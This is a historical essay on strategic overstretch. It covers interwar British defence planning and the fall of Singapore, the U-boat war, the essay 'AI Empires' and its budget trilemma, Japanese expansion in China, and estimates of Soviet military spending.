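In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the cabinet to restart the ten years each day, so the assumption would stay in force unless someone reopened the question. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20, which still included the costs of winding up the First World War, to £102 million in 1932.

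The rule's forecast of ten years of peace was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, so the forecast was correct whenever it was made before September 1929. It was wrong only for the last two and a half years before the cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria and attacked Shanghai.

The problem was how ministers used the forecast. A battleship took four or five years to build, and a gun or armour works that had closed for lack of orders could take longer to replace. Britain could safely wait while war was ten years away, but it had to start preparing when war was perhaps six or seven years away. Because the rolling rule always assumed that war was ten years away, it never told ministers to start. When the cabinet dropped the rule in 1932, it added that this did not justify more spending during the Depression.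 By the time Britain began to rearm seriously in the mid-1930s, it was short of skilled workers and factories as well as money. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, ordered some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

### A fleet that would sail when needed

From 1902, an alliance with Japan protected Britain's Asian colonies cheaply. It ended in the early 1920s, largely because the United States disliked it, and in 1921 the cabinet approved a naval base at Singapore. The navy would not keep battleships there in peacetime. If Japan threatened war, the main fleet would leave Europe, and the garrison would hold the base until the fleet arrived. The base opened in 1938, after long delays, and cost more than £60 million.

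The plan required Britain to have only one serious enemy at a time. In 1939 Britain had 15 battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan had 10. Sending a fleet equal to Japan's would have left at most five ships to face Germany and Italy, and usually fewer, because some of the 15 were always in dock. The plan also required France to hold the western Mediterranean, Japan to give enough warning for a voyage halfway round the world, and the garrison to survive until the fleet arrived. The garrison's survival seemed likely to people who expected an attack from the sea, or who thought Japanese soldiers weren't good enough to fight their way down the peninsula.

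In 1937 the staff in Malaya concluded that Japan could land in Thailand and northern Malaya, even during the monsoon, and advance south by land. Arthur Percival, who worked this out, commanded the defence of Malaya four years later.

In December 1937 the British chiefs of staff told ministers that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be able to protect its trade and territory against Germany, Italy and Japan together. They urged the government to find ways to reduce the number of its enemies, and this advice was one of the more respectable reasons for appeasement.

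British planners kept their promise to send a fleet to Singapore but lengthened the time the garrison would have to hold out before it arrived. They had first expected the fleet to take about six weeks. The period rose to 70 days by early 1939, 90 days in July, and 180 days when war began in Europe. In June 1940, with France beaten and Italy in the war, the British government told Australia and New Zealand that it had no fleet to send. Two months later Churchill, by then prime minister, assured them that Britain would give up the Mediterranean if Japan invaded either country in force. Australia kept most of its trained divisions in the Middle East. Allies who believe a promise arrange their own forces around it, so a promise made without the forces to keep it can leave them weaker than a refusal would.

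Japan learned of Britain's weakness in the Far East fairly soon. In November 1940 a German raider captured the steamer *Automedon*, which was carrying a copy of the British Chiefs of Staff's report on the subject, and Germany passed the report to Tokyo.

### German bombers in 1938 and Japanese soldiers in 1941

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet, estimated that a sixty-day German air attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Planners assumed about fifty casualties for each ton of bombs, a rate derived from German raids in the First World War. At that rate, 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War.

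The estimate overstated both the tonnage and the harm each ton would do. In September 1938 German bombers would have had to fly from Germany without fighter escort, and General Felmy, who would have led the campaign, reported that he lacked the means to make it decisive. Wesley Wark's history of British intelligence, *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), shows that officials underrated German rearmament until about 1936 and then greatly exaggerated it.

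Fear of bombing was one reason British ministers joined France in letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938. They also had only five squadrons of modern fighters, and several dominions did not want to fight. The same fear helped persuade the government to pay for the fighters and radar stations that Britain needed in 1940. An exaggerated threat can lead a state to buy useful defences, as long as they protect it against the right enemy.

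In Asia, British commanders made the opposite mistake by underestimating their enemy. Air Chief Marshal Brooke-Popham, the commander-in-chief in the Far East, saw Japanese soldiers across the Hong Kong border and could not believe they would make an intelligent fighting force. He thought the American Buffalo, a fighter the RAF did not want in Europe, was good enough for Malaya. A description of Japan's much better Zero fighter reached Singapore in 1941, but headquarters had too few intelligence staff to sort through incoming reports, and the squadrons never received it.

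John Ferris, in *Worthy of Some Better Enemy?* (1993), finds less dismissive and better-informed opinions among British officers who had served with Japanese units. He traces much of the error to a habit of judging Japan's army by European standards. The army's failure to finish the war in China seemed to confirm the low opinion. The Russians had even less excuse for underestimating Japan in 1904, but the British could have learned from Russia's example.

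The low estimate of Japan was also convenient. With 158 aircraft where it needed 336, the government could believe either that it was in serious danger or that Japan was second-rate, and the second belief required no decision. The air force stood to gain from a high estimate of German bombers, which helped it compete with the army and navy for money. These motives don't prove that anyone was dishonest, but they suggest that a cabinet should look hardest at whichever estimate makes its existing plans affordable.

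### Seventy days in Malaya

When the war with Japan began, Britain had about 88,000 troops in Malaya, more than two-fifths of them Indian, and no tanks. It had 158 serviceable front-line aircraft there, while the chiefs of staff thought 336 necessary and local commanders had asked for 566. General Yamashita's army of roughly 70,000 men had more than 200 tanks and the support of more than 500 aircraft.

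British aircraft sighted the invasion convoys on 6 December. Brooke-Popham had a plan to occupy the likely landing beaches in Thailand first, and London had just given him authority to order it. He hesitated, because if the ships were only a feint he would have violated Thai neutrality for nothing. Shortly after midnight on 8 December, local time, the Japanese landed at Kota Bharu in northern Malaya, and then on the Thai beaches he had meant to hold. Stalin had held his troops back in June out of a similar worry about provocation.

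By then a small part of the promised fleet had arrived. Churchill wanted a few fast ships in Singapore to deter Japan, while the Admiralty preferred to assemble a larger force of older ships in the Indian Ocean first. Churchill largely got his way. The new battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, launched in 1916, reached Singapore on 2 December with four destroyers. The aircraft carrier the Admiralty had earmarked for them had run aground off Jamaica.

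Admiral Phillips took the two ships north on the evening of 8 December to attack the landings, knowing he would have no fighter cover there. He turned back after Japanese aircraft spotted him, then went to investigate a false report of another landing. He kept radio silence, so the fighters that could have helped did not know where he was. On 10 December about 85 Japanese aircraft from bases in Indochina sank both ships in roughly two hours. The attack killed 840 sailors, and Japan lost three or four planes. Aircraft had never before sunk a modern battleship under way at sea.

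The army did little better. It had spread out to protect airfields in the north, which the air force soon abandoned. On 7 January 1942 Japanese tanks broke through at the Slim River and wrecked two Indian brigades within hours. Kuala Lumpur fell on 11 January, and the last defenders withdrew to Singapore island on 31 January. The Japanese crossed the strait on the night of 8 February, and Percival surrendered on 15 February. The defence had lasted 70 days, which happened to be the time that planners in early 1939 had allowed for the fleet to arrive.

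The official British history gives 138,708 losses on the British side, more than 130,000 of them prisoners, against 9,824 Japanese casualties. Yamashita had fewer men than Percival on the island and was running short of shells. He later described his attack as a bluff. Percival had a failing water supply and a city full of refugees, and he did not know how weak his opponent was.

### A priority or a blunder?

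Churchill gave the best defence of his government on 27 January 1942, before Singapore fell, when he told the House of Commons that Britain could never have fought Germany and Italy on its own while also being fully prepared for Japan in the Far East. On this view, Malaya was weakly defended because ministers had ranked it below Britain itself, the Atlantic and the Middle East, as any sensible government would have done.

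Britain was also supplying the Soviet Union, and by the end of 1941 it had delivered about 700 aircraft and more than 450 tanks. A quarter of those aircraft would have brought Malaya up to the 336 that the chiefs wanted. Yet sending them to Stalin was a reasonable choice. Paine, in *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, says that between two-thirds and three-quarters of Germany's ground forces were always fighting the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, Britain would have faced nearly all of those forces.

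Paine also lists the conditions that the naval theorist Julian Corbett thought a distant campaign should meet. The state should control the local sea, be able to reach the theatre more easily than its enemy can, and send only forces whose loss would not endanger its own territory. She does not apply these conditions to Singapore, but Britain failed to meet the first two in Malaya in 1941. Japan's bombers were a few hours away in Indochina, while British reinforcements needed weeks to arrive. Corbett's conditions would have favoured giving up northern Malaya, or keeping the ships out of reach until the fleet was large enough.

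The defence therefore accounts better for Malaya's shortage of aircraft than for what commanders did with the forces they had. The war in Europe did not require Phillips to keep radio silence when he needed fighters, or Percival to leave Singapore's northern shore almost without fixed defences. Nor did the shortage force London to keep reassuring Australia. At the end of December the Australian prime minister, John Curtin, wrote that his country now looked to America. Britain probably could not have saved Singapore in 1941, but it could have lost fewer men there and warned its allies sooner.

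### The U-boats

While Britain was short of ships in Asia, it was also struggling to protect its own supplies. It imported about half its food and nearly all its oil. Germany had come close to cutting off these imports with submarines in 1917, but twenty years later the British naval staff believed the danger had passed. They trusted asdic, an early form of sonar, which finds a submerged submarine by bouncing sound off it.

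German U-boats learned to attack in groups at night on the surface, where asdic could hardly detect them. The prewar judgement had some basis, since Germany began the war with only 57 U-boats, fewer than half of them fit for the open Atlantic. But in June 1940 Germany gained the French coast. Paine notes that British escorts then had to accompany convoys 400 miles further west, just after the navy had lost many destroyers off Norway and at Dunkirk. British planners had misjudged how submarines would attack and had not considered that France might fall.

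Stephen Roskill's official history, *The War at Sea*, gives the losses of Allied and neutral merchant ships, here in millions of gross tons:

| | Sunk by U-boats | Lost to all enemy action |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1941 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 1942 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 1943 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Losses stayed level in 1941 partly because the British could read German naval messages and steer convoys away from waiting U-boats. By Paine's account, this may have saved up to 2 million tons of shipping. In early 1942 the Germans added a fourth rotor to their naval Enigma machines, and the British could not read the messages for most of the year. American entry into the war at first made matters worse. Admiral King, the head of the US Navy, did not organise convoys along the east coast, where city lights silhouetted passing ships. The United States lost more than a million tons in three months before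 he changed his mind.

The reversal came in the spring of 1943. Long-range aircraft and small escort carriers began to cover the middle of the Atlantic, which land-based planes had been unable to reach, and the codebreakers were reading German messages again. New radar found U-boats on the surface at night and in fog. The Germans had radar too, contrary to Paine's claim, but they had nothing to match these short-wave sets and for months could not detect their signals. In May the Germans lost 41 U-boats, and Admiral Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic.

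Paine thinks American shipyards may have mattered even more than the fighting. The Allies built about 7 million tons of merchant ships in 1942, slightly less than they lost. In 1943 they built over 14 million, about 11 million more than they lost. Dönitz had been trying to sink ships faster than the Allies could replace them, and at that rate of building no likely number of U-boats would have been enough.

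She also says that Germany almost sank enough ships to defeat Britain. Other historians doubt this. In *Hitler's U-Boat War*, Clay Blair calculates that around 99 percent of the merchant ships in transatlantic convoys arrived. Britain was in serious difficulty in 1942, when imports were less than half their prewar level, but it was not close to starvation because rationing and extra ploughing kept people fed.

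Some of the difficulty came from how Britain used the forces it had. A few dozen long-range aircraft were enough to close the mid-Atlantic gap, but the air force delayed releasing them because it wanted heavy bombers for raids on Germany. The larger problem, that Britain had more commitments than its forces could meet, lasted throughout the war. Britain survived it because the Soviet Union supplied most of the soldiers and the United States most of the ships.

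### The trilemma in "AI Empires"

A state without such allies would have to pay for everything itself. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt's *AI Empires* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) raises this problem about the United States and China, which it calls empires because other states depend on them for models, chips and computing services. It argues that empires seldom fall to outside enemies and more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold. On this view, the AI race may be decided by who can finance it rather than by who first builds a machine with general intelligence.

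They express this as a trilemma in which a great power may manage two of technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three.

In a strict trilemma, logic rules out having all three things at once. For instance, a country that fixes its exchange rate and lets money cross its borders freely cannot also set its own interest rates. *AI Empires* describes a looser constraint, in which technology, commitments and welfare compete for one budget. Their public costs, *T* + *C* + *W*, must not exceed *R*, the amount the state can raise in taxes and sustainable borrowing. How much of each a state can have depends on the size of *R*, and the constraint does not limit the state to two of the three.

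Spending on a technology such as AI, unlike spending on battleships, may also increase *R*. Suppose AI raised American growth from 2 to 3 percent a year for ten years. The economy would end up about 10 percent larger than without the increase. The federal government collects around 17 percent of output, so it would have roughly $620 billion more a year at 2024 prices, about 70 percent of what it spent on defence in 2024. Nobody knows whether AI will raise growth this much.

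It also matters who pays for *T*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. American leadership in AI therefore takes very little from the budget that pays for pensions. AI and pensions still compete indirectly, since government and companies borrow from the same savers, and the state might have to step in if investors lost confidence. The trilemma fits China somewhat better on this point, because China's AI effort relies more on state banks and public debt, although Chinese welfare is less generous.

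### Debt and defence

According to the essay, the United States spent more on interest in 2024 (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). *Ferguson's Law* (Ferguson, 2025) had already proposed that a great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be one.

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, so which is larger depends on what counts as defence. Veterans' benefits, a delayed cost of past wars, came to more than $300 billion, and including them would put defence far ahead. Interest payments were much smaller a few years earlier, and their growth is more worrying than the fact that they passed defence spending.

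British history gives Ferguson's rule mixed support. In the 1920s the government paid more than twice as much in interest as it spent on its forces, and interest remained the larger expense until rearmament in the late 1930s. This fits the rule well, and the years of the Ten Year Rule are a better example of it than 1945. But interest also exceeded military spending for decades after 1815, when debts from the wars against Napoleon were about twice national output, and in those decades Britain became the strongest power in the world. It had no rival at sea and its economy was growing fast. High interest payments are dangerous when a threat appears before the debt has shrunk, and that danger can't be judged from the ratio of interest to military spending alone.

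The economist Andrew Watt objects to the essay's whole treatment of debt. He distinguishes financial claims from real resources, such as the workers and steel that can make either guns or butter, and debt in a country's own currency from debt in a foreign one. American debts are in dollars, which the United States issues, so he does not think they can crush it. He is right that it cannot run out of dollars as Britain did. But a government that creates money to pay its creditors may cause inflation, and it will still need the workers and steel. Britain's shortage of armourers in the 1930s was a shortage of real resources, which better public finances in 1936 would not have fixed quickly.

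### What Britain's decline can prove

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt say that after 1945 the debts of two world wars forced London to sell imperial assets to pay for a welfare state at home. Government debt was then around two and a half times national output. Britain faced a similar trade-off in 1951, when the Labour government began charging patients for false teeth and spectacles to help pay for rearmament during the Korean War. Three ministers resigned over the decision.

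The order of events is less clear than the essay suggests. Britain sold more than £1 billion of foreign investments to buy supplies during the war, before the postwar welfare state existed. It left India in 1947 chiefly because it could no longer govern against Indian opposition. It then kept large forces east of Suez for another two decades while also running a national health service and building nuclear weapons. It announced the withdrawal of those forces in January 1968, two months after a currency crisis. Much of its trouble came from foreign claims. It owed large sums to India and Egypt and had borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States. When it let holders of pounds change them into dollars in July 1947, its reserves drained so fast that it had to stop after five weeks. This supports Watt's distinction and makes Britain in 1945 a poor guide to a country that borrows in its own currency.

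The essay also cites the years before 1914, when Britain nearly doubled its naval spending to stay ahead of Germany just as it introduced old-age pensions. Yet for a time Britain stayed ahead, paid the pensions and kept the empire, mainly by raising taxes on the rich. The trilemma therefore works better as a warning that voters and taxpayers will at some point resist than as a rule about what a treasury can afford. Wertheim (2026) makes a similar point in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that American foreign policy has grown more demanding while Americans have wanted more attention to their own affairs.

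### Taiwan as a distant commitment

According to the essay, TSMC is still irreplaceable in chipmaking and the risk of a war over Taiwan has not passed. The first claim is roughly right for now. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but too few to supply American laboratories if the factories in Taiwan stopped. But the claim applies only to the next few years, and each new plant elsewhere weakens it.

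This dependence is a problem for the trilemma. In the essay, technological leadership and foreign commitments compete for the same money, so a state could protect one by trimming the other. But if the American lead in AI relies on factories in Taiwan, giving up the commitment to the island would also put that lead at risk. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether AI might reward restraint abroad. In Taiwan's case, restraint would put much less at risk once the factories had moved.

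Singapore is a useful comparison, though the United States is far stronger in the Pacific than Britain was. An American plan to relieve Taiwan also depends on warning, on having ships free from other theatres, and on the island holding out until they arrive. Planners could track how many days they assume the island must hold out. Britain's figure for Singapore rose from 42 to 180 days while its official promise of relief stayed the same. Ministers should have concluded from that increase that the promise had already failed, before Japan tested it.

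The essay proposes easing the strain through diplomacy. It favours limits on AI models that could carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous organisms, with thresholds to meet before release, but acknowledges that such limits would be hard to supervise. The British chiefs of staff also turned to diplomacy in 1937, when they asked the government to reduce the number of Britain's potential enemies. The 1902 alliance with Japan had let Britain bring battleships home from Asia, but diplomacy failed in 1938 because Hitler did not intend to stop expanding. American and Chinese leaders would have to judge whether the other side would keep an agreement, and neither could rely on the other's word without a way to check what its laboratories train.

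## How expansion outruns what a state can sustain: Japan in China and the Soviet Union in the Cold War

Britain overreached by keeping old promises with smaller forces. Japan after 1931 and the Soviet Union after 1945 kept adding territory, clients and enemies until their economies could not support them all. Even so, Japan won most of its battles in China, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union had drawn level with the United States in nuclear weapons and was gaining allies in Africa and Asia. A state in that position can choose to stop, but it has to recognise the need to while things still seem to be going well.

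### Two accounts of going too far

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, held that an attack weakens as it continues. In *Culminating Point of the Attack*, a chapter of *On War*, he argues that the attacker gains things to bargain with at a peace conference but immediately loses fighting strength. A few attacks lead straight to peace, but most leave the attacker with just enough strength to hold on and wait. An attacker who goes further risks a counterattack stronger than the original attack.

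Paine distinguishes two limits. In a battle or campaign, an army that advances past the culminating point of attack outruns its supplies. The culminating point of victory concerns the purpose of the war. A state can miss it by stopping when it could have gained more or by pressing on until a third party intervenes.

In 1895 Japan took more territory from China than it could keep. Its army could have gone on beating China's, but the government had recalled Yamagata, a field commander, because it feared he would march on Beijing. Japan still made China cede the Liaodong peninsula, which includes Port Arthur. Within a week Russia, Germany and France told Japan to give the peninsula back, and it did.

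The historian Paul Kennedy made a similar argument about whole empires in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (Kennedy, 2023) explains his argument that military strength rests on economic strength, and that no country stays first for ever because economies grow at different rates. In *The United States*, the book's most disputed part, he warned Washington of "imperial overstretch", meaning that the country's interests and obligations had come to exceed its power to defend them all at once. Commitments change more slowly than economies, and the United States had taken on many of its own decades earlier, when it was relatively stronger. Such a state tends to spend more on defence and less on investment, so its economy grows more slowly and its commitments become even harder to afford.

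The main objection came from Walt Rostow, an economic historian who had been President Johnson's national security adviser during the Vietnam War. Rostow (1988), in *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, accuses Kennedy of confusing two kinds of state. Habsburg Spain, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany tried to dominate their regions, which provoked nationalist resistance and hostile coalitions and made each further step harder. Britain mostly tried to stop anyone else from dominating Europe, and such a state can usually find allies to share the burden. Britain declined because other countries industrialised too, which a smaller navy would not have prevented. Rostow groups the United States with Britain.

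Figures also supported his argument. American military spending fell from 13.2 percent of national output at the peak of the Korean War to 8.9 percent in 1967 and 6.5 percent in late 1987, so a growing military burden could not explain the country's troubles. Nor does a lighter burden guarantee growth. Britain's military burden fell in the years to 1978 while its economy deteriorated, and Taiwan grew much faster than the United States despite a heavier burden.

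Rostow's distinction is more useful than his way of applying it. He counts Vietnam as a balance-of-power war, though many Vietnamese saw the Americans as foreigners suppressing their independence, and whether a coalition forms depends on the neighbours' view. Another weakness of Kennedy's argument is that it doesn't say when the leading power will lose its place, which makes it nearly impossible to refute. Kennedy recalls that when his book came out, the Soviet Union still appeared secure and Japan's rise seemed assured. He concedes that three years later might have been too late to publish it.

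Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, counted this as the fifth wave of American declinism since the 1950s. According to War on the Rocks, he and Joseph Nye thought such predictions had a poor record and denied that defence spending was necessarily a drain. But Huntington did not want the pessimists to stop, writing that they "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2026). Their predictions can play that role only in a country where people may publish them, as they could not in wartime Japan or in the Soviet Union before Gorbachev.

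### Japan stops in 1905

By the Battle of Mukden in early 1905, Japan was putting boys and old men into its army, while Russia could still field 125,000 more soldiers. Yamagata reported that Japan had lost many officers it could not easily replace. A defeat would also have led foreign lenders to raise Japan's interest rates or stop lending to it, just as it ran out of men. The chief of staff in Manchuria remarked that if you start a fire, you have to put it out. Because both its army and its credit were at risk, Japan sought the American mediation its leaders had been preparing since before the war.

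The peace hurt Japan's leaders politically. Japanese negotiators asked Russia for an indemnity, dropped the demand when the Russians refused, and settled for half of Sakhalin. Japan had occupied the island that summer, on Roosevelt's suggestion, to have something to trade. Japanese newspapers had reported little but victories, and ministers could not tell the public how close the army was to exhaustion without also telling the Russians. On 5 September, the day of the signing, crowds rioted in Tokyo and burned police posts, and the government declared martial law.

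Japan's leaders kept their aims small enough for Russia to concede and looked for a way to end the war before they needed one, but they could not choose the day it ended. Paine's claim that Japan quit "exactly" at the culminating point of victory is therefore too precise. By her own account, Japan's army may have reached the culminating point of attack as early as September 1904, and Russia turned down talks in March 1905.

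A small group of elder statesmen, some of them soldiers, had governed together since the 1870s and restrained Japan's expansion. They could weigh the army's wishes against those of the treasury and the diplomats because they knew the people in charge of each and could overrule them. The constitution of 1889 gave no cabinet this power and put the army and navy directly under the emperor, so civilian control depended on personal authority from the start. The old statesmen died without successors of the same standing. Paine adds that victory over China in 1895 had already raised the army's prestige at the civilians' expense, although the effects took decades to appear. Victory over Russia must have raised it further.

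### Japan fails to stop after 1931

On 18 September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded Japan's railway in Manchuria, set off a bomb beside the track, blamed Chinese soldiers, and began to seize the whole region. The cabinet tried to limit the fighting, then accepted the result and funded it. In May 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. From 1936 only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister.

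Japan might have kept Manchuria if it had gone no further. Western governments refused to recognise the conquest, but none fought over it, and in May 1933 China signed a truce that left Japan in control. The officers responsible had succeeded by disobeying orders, and others concluded that they could do the same. In 1936 Ishiwara Kanji, who had planned the seizure of 1931 and now worked at army headquarters, went to Manchuria to stop the officers there from meddling in Inner Mongolia, and one of them, Mutō Akira, told him they were only following his example.

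Full-scale war with China began in July 1937, after a skirmish near Beijing. The army minister, Sugiyama Hajime, told the emperor it would be over in about a month, but the battle for Shanghai alone took three. In December Japanese troops captured the capital, Nanjing, and murdered enormous numbers of civilians and prisoners there. Germany had been passing peace terms between the two sides. Japan now had something to bargain with, in Clausewitz's sense, and its government made its terms harsher.

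In January 1938 the army's general staff wanted to keep negotiating, because it feared the Soviet Union and did not want its divisions stuck in China. The civilian prime minister, Konoe, and his foreign minister refused, and on 16 January Konoe announced that Japan would no longer deal with Chiang Kai-shek's government. Weak civilian control explains 1931 much better than it explains this decision. The capture of Nanjing seems to have been the main cause, because ministers thought they had won and saw no reason to settle.

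Chiang moved his government inland and fought on. In November 1938 Konoe proclaimed a "new order in East Asia", a much larger aim than Japan had started with. Japan also faced more opponents. The Soviet Union sent China aircraft and pilots, and in 1939 it beat the Kwantung Army in a border battle. Britain and the United States lent China money. In 1940 Japan entered northern Indochina to cut a supply route. In September 1941 Sugiyama told the emperor that a southern campaign would take about three months. The emperor reminded him of his 1937 forecast, and when Sugiyama replied that China was very large, the emperor asked whether the Pacific was not larger still. By the end of that year Japan had lost around 180,000 dead in China and was also at war with the United States and Britain.

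Paine writes that Japan wanted to contain communism in China and make the country stable enough for business. It achieved neither. The Chinese Communist Party had about 40,000 members in 1937 and more than a million by 1945, many of them recruited behind Japanese lines. Paine also describes an instructor at the army's war college who announced in mid-1943 that the main course would switch from Soviet to American tactics, and said he knew nothing about American tactics. Most of the army's fighting had been in China, but China was not the course's main subject before or after the switch.

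Japan's need to borrow also no longer restrained its military spending. In 1904 and 1905 it had borrowed heavily in London and New York, where lenders could refuse. From 1932 the government sold its bonds to the Bank of Japan, which could create the money to buy them. Takahashi Korekiyo began this as finance minister to end a depression, but by the time he tried to limit the army's share of spending, he had become one of the army's targets. By 1938 the military accounted for roughly three-quarters of central government spending. Inflation and shortages still limited what Japan could spend, but the cabinet no longer had lenders whose refusal would warn it that it had reached that limit.

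### What the Soviet Union spent on defence

The claim that military spending ruined the Soviet Union depends on how much it spent, and estimates run from 3 to 70 percent of national output. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in July 1989, collects several of them. *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, a January 1988 newspaper story, gives another from a volume published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Paine's *Why Russia Lost the Cold War* gives the highest.

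| Who | Percent of output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yazov, Soviet defence minister, March 1989 | 3 | The official line |
| Gorbachev, May 1989 | 9 | A revised official figure |
| Scholars writing for SIPRI | 10–15 | Unexplained funds in the budget, and statistics on the economy and labour |
| CIA and its Pentagon counterpart, the DIA | 15–17 | Known military programmes and what each would cost |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group | 23–25 | Also counts most military research, pensions and parts of the space programme |
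| Paine | 40–50, perhaps 70 | Statistics released after the Cold War. The top figure adds infrastructure |

The spread comes partly from scope and partly from prices. Soviet officials set prices themselves, so they could decide what a tank cost. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* shows that defence took 8 percent of output at rouble prices and 11 percent at dollar prices. In the mid-1970s the agency roughly doubled its own estimate, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, after concluding that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had thought. The revision meant that the army was a less efficient buyer than the CIA had assumed, not that it had grown.

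The size of the Soviet economy was also uncertain. Suppose the armed forces cost 15 units and managers report that the economy produces 100, a burden of 15 percent. If the economy actually produces 60, the burden is 25 percent. Soviet managers had a strong incentive to exaggerate because their careers depended on meeting the plan. Paine recalls that Soviet television output looked impressive because officials measured it by weight.

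In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, Harrison (2003) concludes that Soviet secrecy left no good measure of defence spending. He examines a document from 1982 that points to a higher figure than anyone had proposed, but he finds many puzzles in it and is not sure it is authentic.

Paine's top figure of 70 percent is hard to believe. At the height of the Second World War, with the German army deep inside the country, the Soviet Union devoted about 60 percent of its output to defence. A state that spent 70 percent in peacetime would have had very little left for food, housing and new factories. Counting every railway and steelworks that the army might use could produce that number, but civilians used them too. An estimate of 15 to 25 percent is easier to defend. Even that is two to four times the American share, which the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* put at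 6.7 percent in 1986.

### Allies, Afghanistan, China and oil

The Soviet Union spent heavily on its allies. It sold oil cheaply to Eastern Europe, bought Cuban sugar at high prices, and supported governments in Angola, Ethiopia, South Yemen and Nicaragua. Paine notes that many of these countries depended on exporting raw materials, whose prices fell in the early 1980s, so they needed more help just as Moscow could give less. Unusually for an empire, the people of Eastern Europe were on the whole richer and better educated than the Russians who ruled them. In 1983 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated that the empire was costing a few percent of Soviet output a year, a large sum for an economy growing at 2 percent.

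The war in Afghanistan cost the Soviet Union less money than people often suppose. The CIA estimated in 1987 that it had cost some 15 billion roubles by the end of 1986, only about 2 percent of Soviet defence spending in those years. The Soviet Union kept around 100,000 soldiers there for most of the 1980s, and about 15,000 died. Georgy Arbatov, the leading Soviet expert on the United States, called it "our Vietnam". As in Vietnam, the war mainly damaged the army's reputation and the government's standing, and it brought in third parties. The United States and others armed the resistance, and President Carter began the military build-up that Reagan enlarged.

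The quarrel with China was probably the Soviet Union's most expensive mistake. The two countries fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet diplomats sounded out the Americans about a nuclear strike on China, which Washington opposed. China then decided that the Soviet Union was its main enemy and turned to the United States. Moscow already kept a huge army facing Western Europe, and it now built a second, mechanised and nuclear-armed, along its border with China, one of the longest in the world. It more than doubled its divisions there within about ten years. Paine asks Americans to imagine paying to garrison their borders with Canada and Mexico in the same way.

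Oil revenue hid the problem for a while. The Soviet Union had found huge oil fields in Siberia around 1960, and the price of oil rose steeply after 1973. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Paine, says that oil brought in 80 percent of hard currency earnings between 1973 and 1985, which is about right if gas is included. Paine says it supplied up to 55 percent of the Soviet budget, which is probably too high, because the budget drew mainly on sales taxes and the profits of state enterprises. The government used the hard currency to buy grain, which the country needed partly because 20 to 40 percent of its own crops rotted. In early 1986 the oil price fell by more than half, and the government had to borrow because it had saved almost nothing.

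### Copying IBM

In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet engineers were then designing respectable machines too, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which could perform about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories and institutes built many types of computer that could not share programs, and software was scarce.

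In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that it and its allies would build copies of IBM's System/360. There was a good case for this, since compatible machines could run thousands of existing programs. Lebedev objected, and would have preferred to work with a British manufacturer on newer designs. The copies began to appear in 1972, after IBM had moved on to its next family, the System/370. A country that waits for a rival's product, takes it apart and learns to make it will always trail by however long those steps take, which in this case was about eight years.

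Yet copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible machines in the 1970s and became serious competitors to IBM. Their customers could buy from IBM if the Japanese machine was slow or broke down, but a Soviet factory met its target when it delivered the computer, whether or not anyone could use it. Soviet managers who hid stocks from the planners also did not want accurate records. By the late 1980s Americans had tens of millions of personal computers, while the Soviet Union probably had a few hundred thousand. Paine connects this gap with the arms race, since the Americans were putting chips into missiles and the Soviet Union could not keep up.

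### Did American arms spending do it?

Paine discusses more than a dozen explanations of the Soviet defeat, some of which concern what others did. Reagan built up American forces and armed anti-communist rebels. American submarines hunted Soviet missile submarines in their home waters, threatening the weapons Moscow relied on to retaliate. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975 to get its borders recognised, and dissidents then held it to the human rights clauses.

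Other explanations for the Soviet collapse are internal. The planned economy misused capital and labour, and the union's subject peoples all revolted at the same time. Gorbachev expected Eastern Europe to be grateful, but independence movements arose there instead. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but the army never crushed the protest movements as China's did in June 1989. Boris Yeltsin eventually signed the agreement that dissolved the union.

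She ends with two opposite readings of the same list. Either a system with so many faults was bound to fail, or its failure took every cause together and the West barely won. She asks only for a better answer than "Ronnie did it" and doesn't choose between the two readings.

The list covers at least three events. The Soviet economy stagnated from the mid-1970s, Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Arms spending could well have contributed to the stagnation, but it does less to explain the other two.

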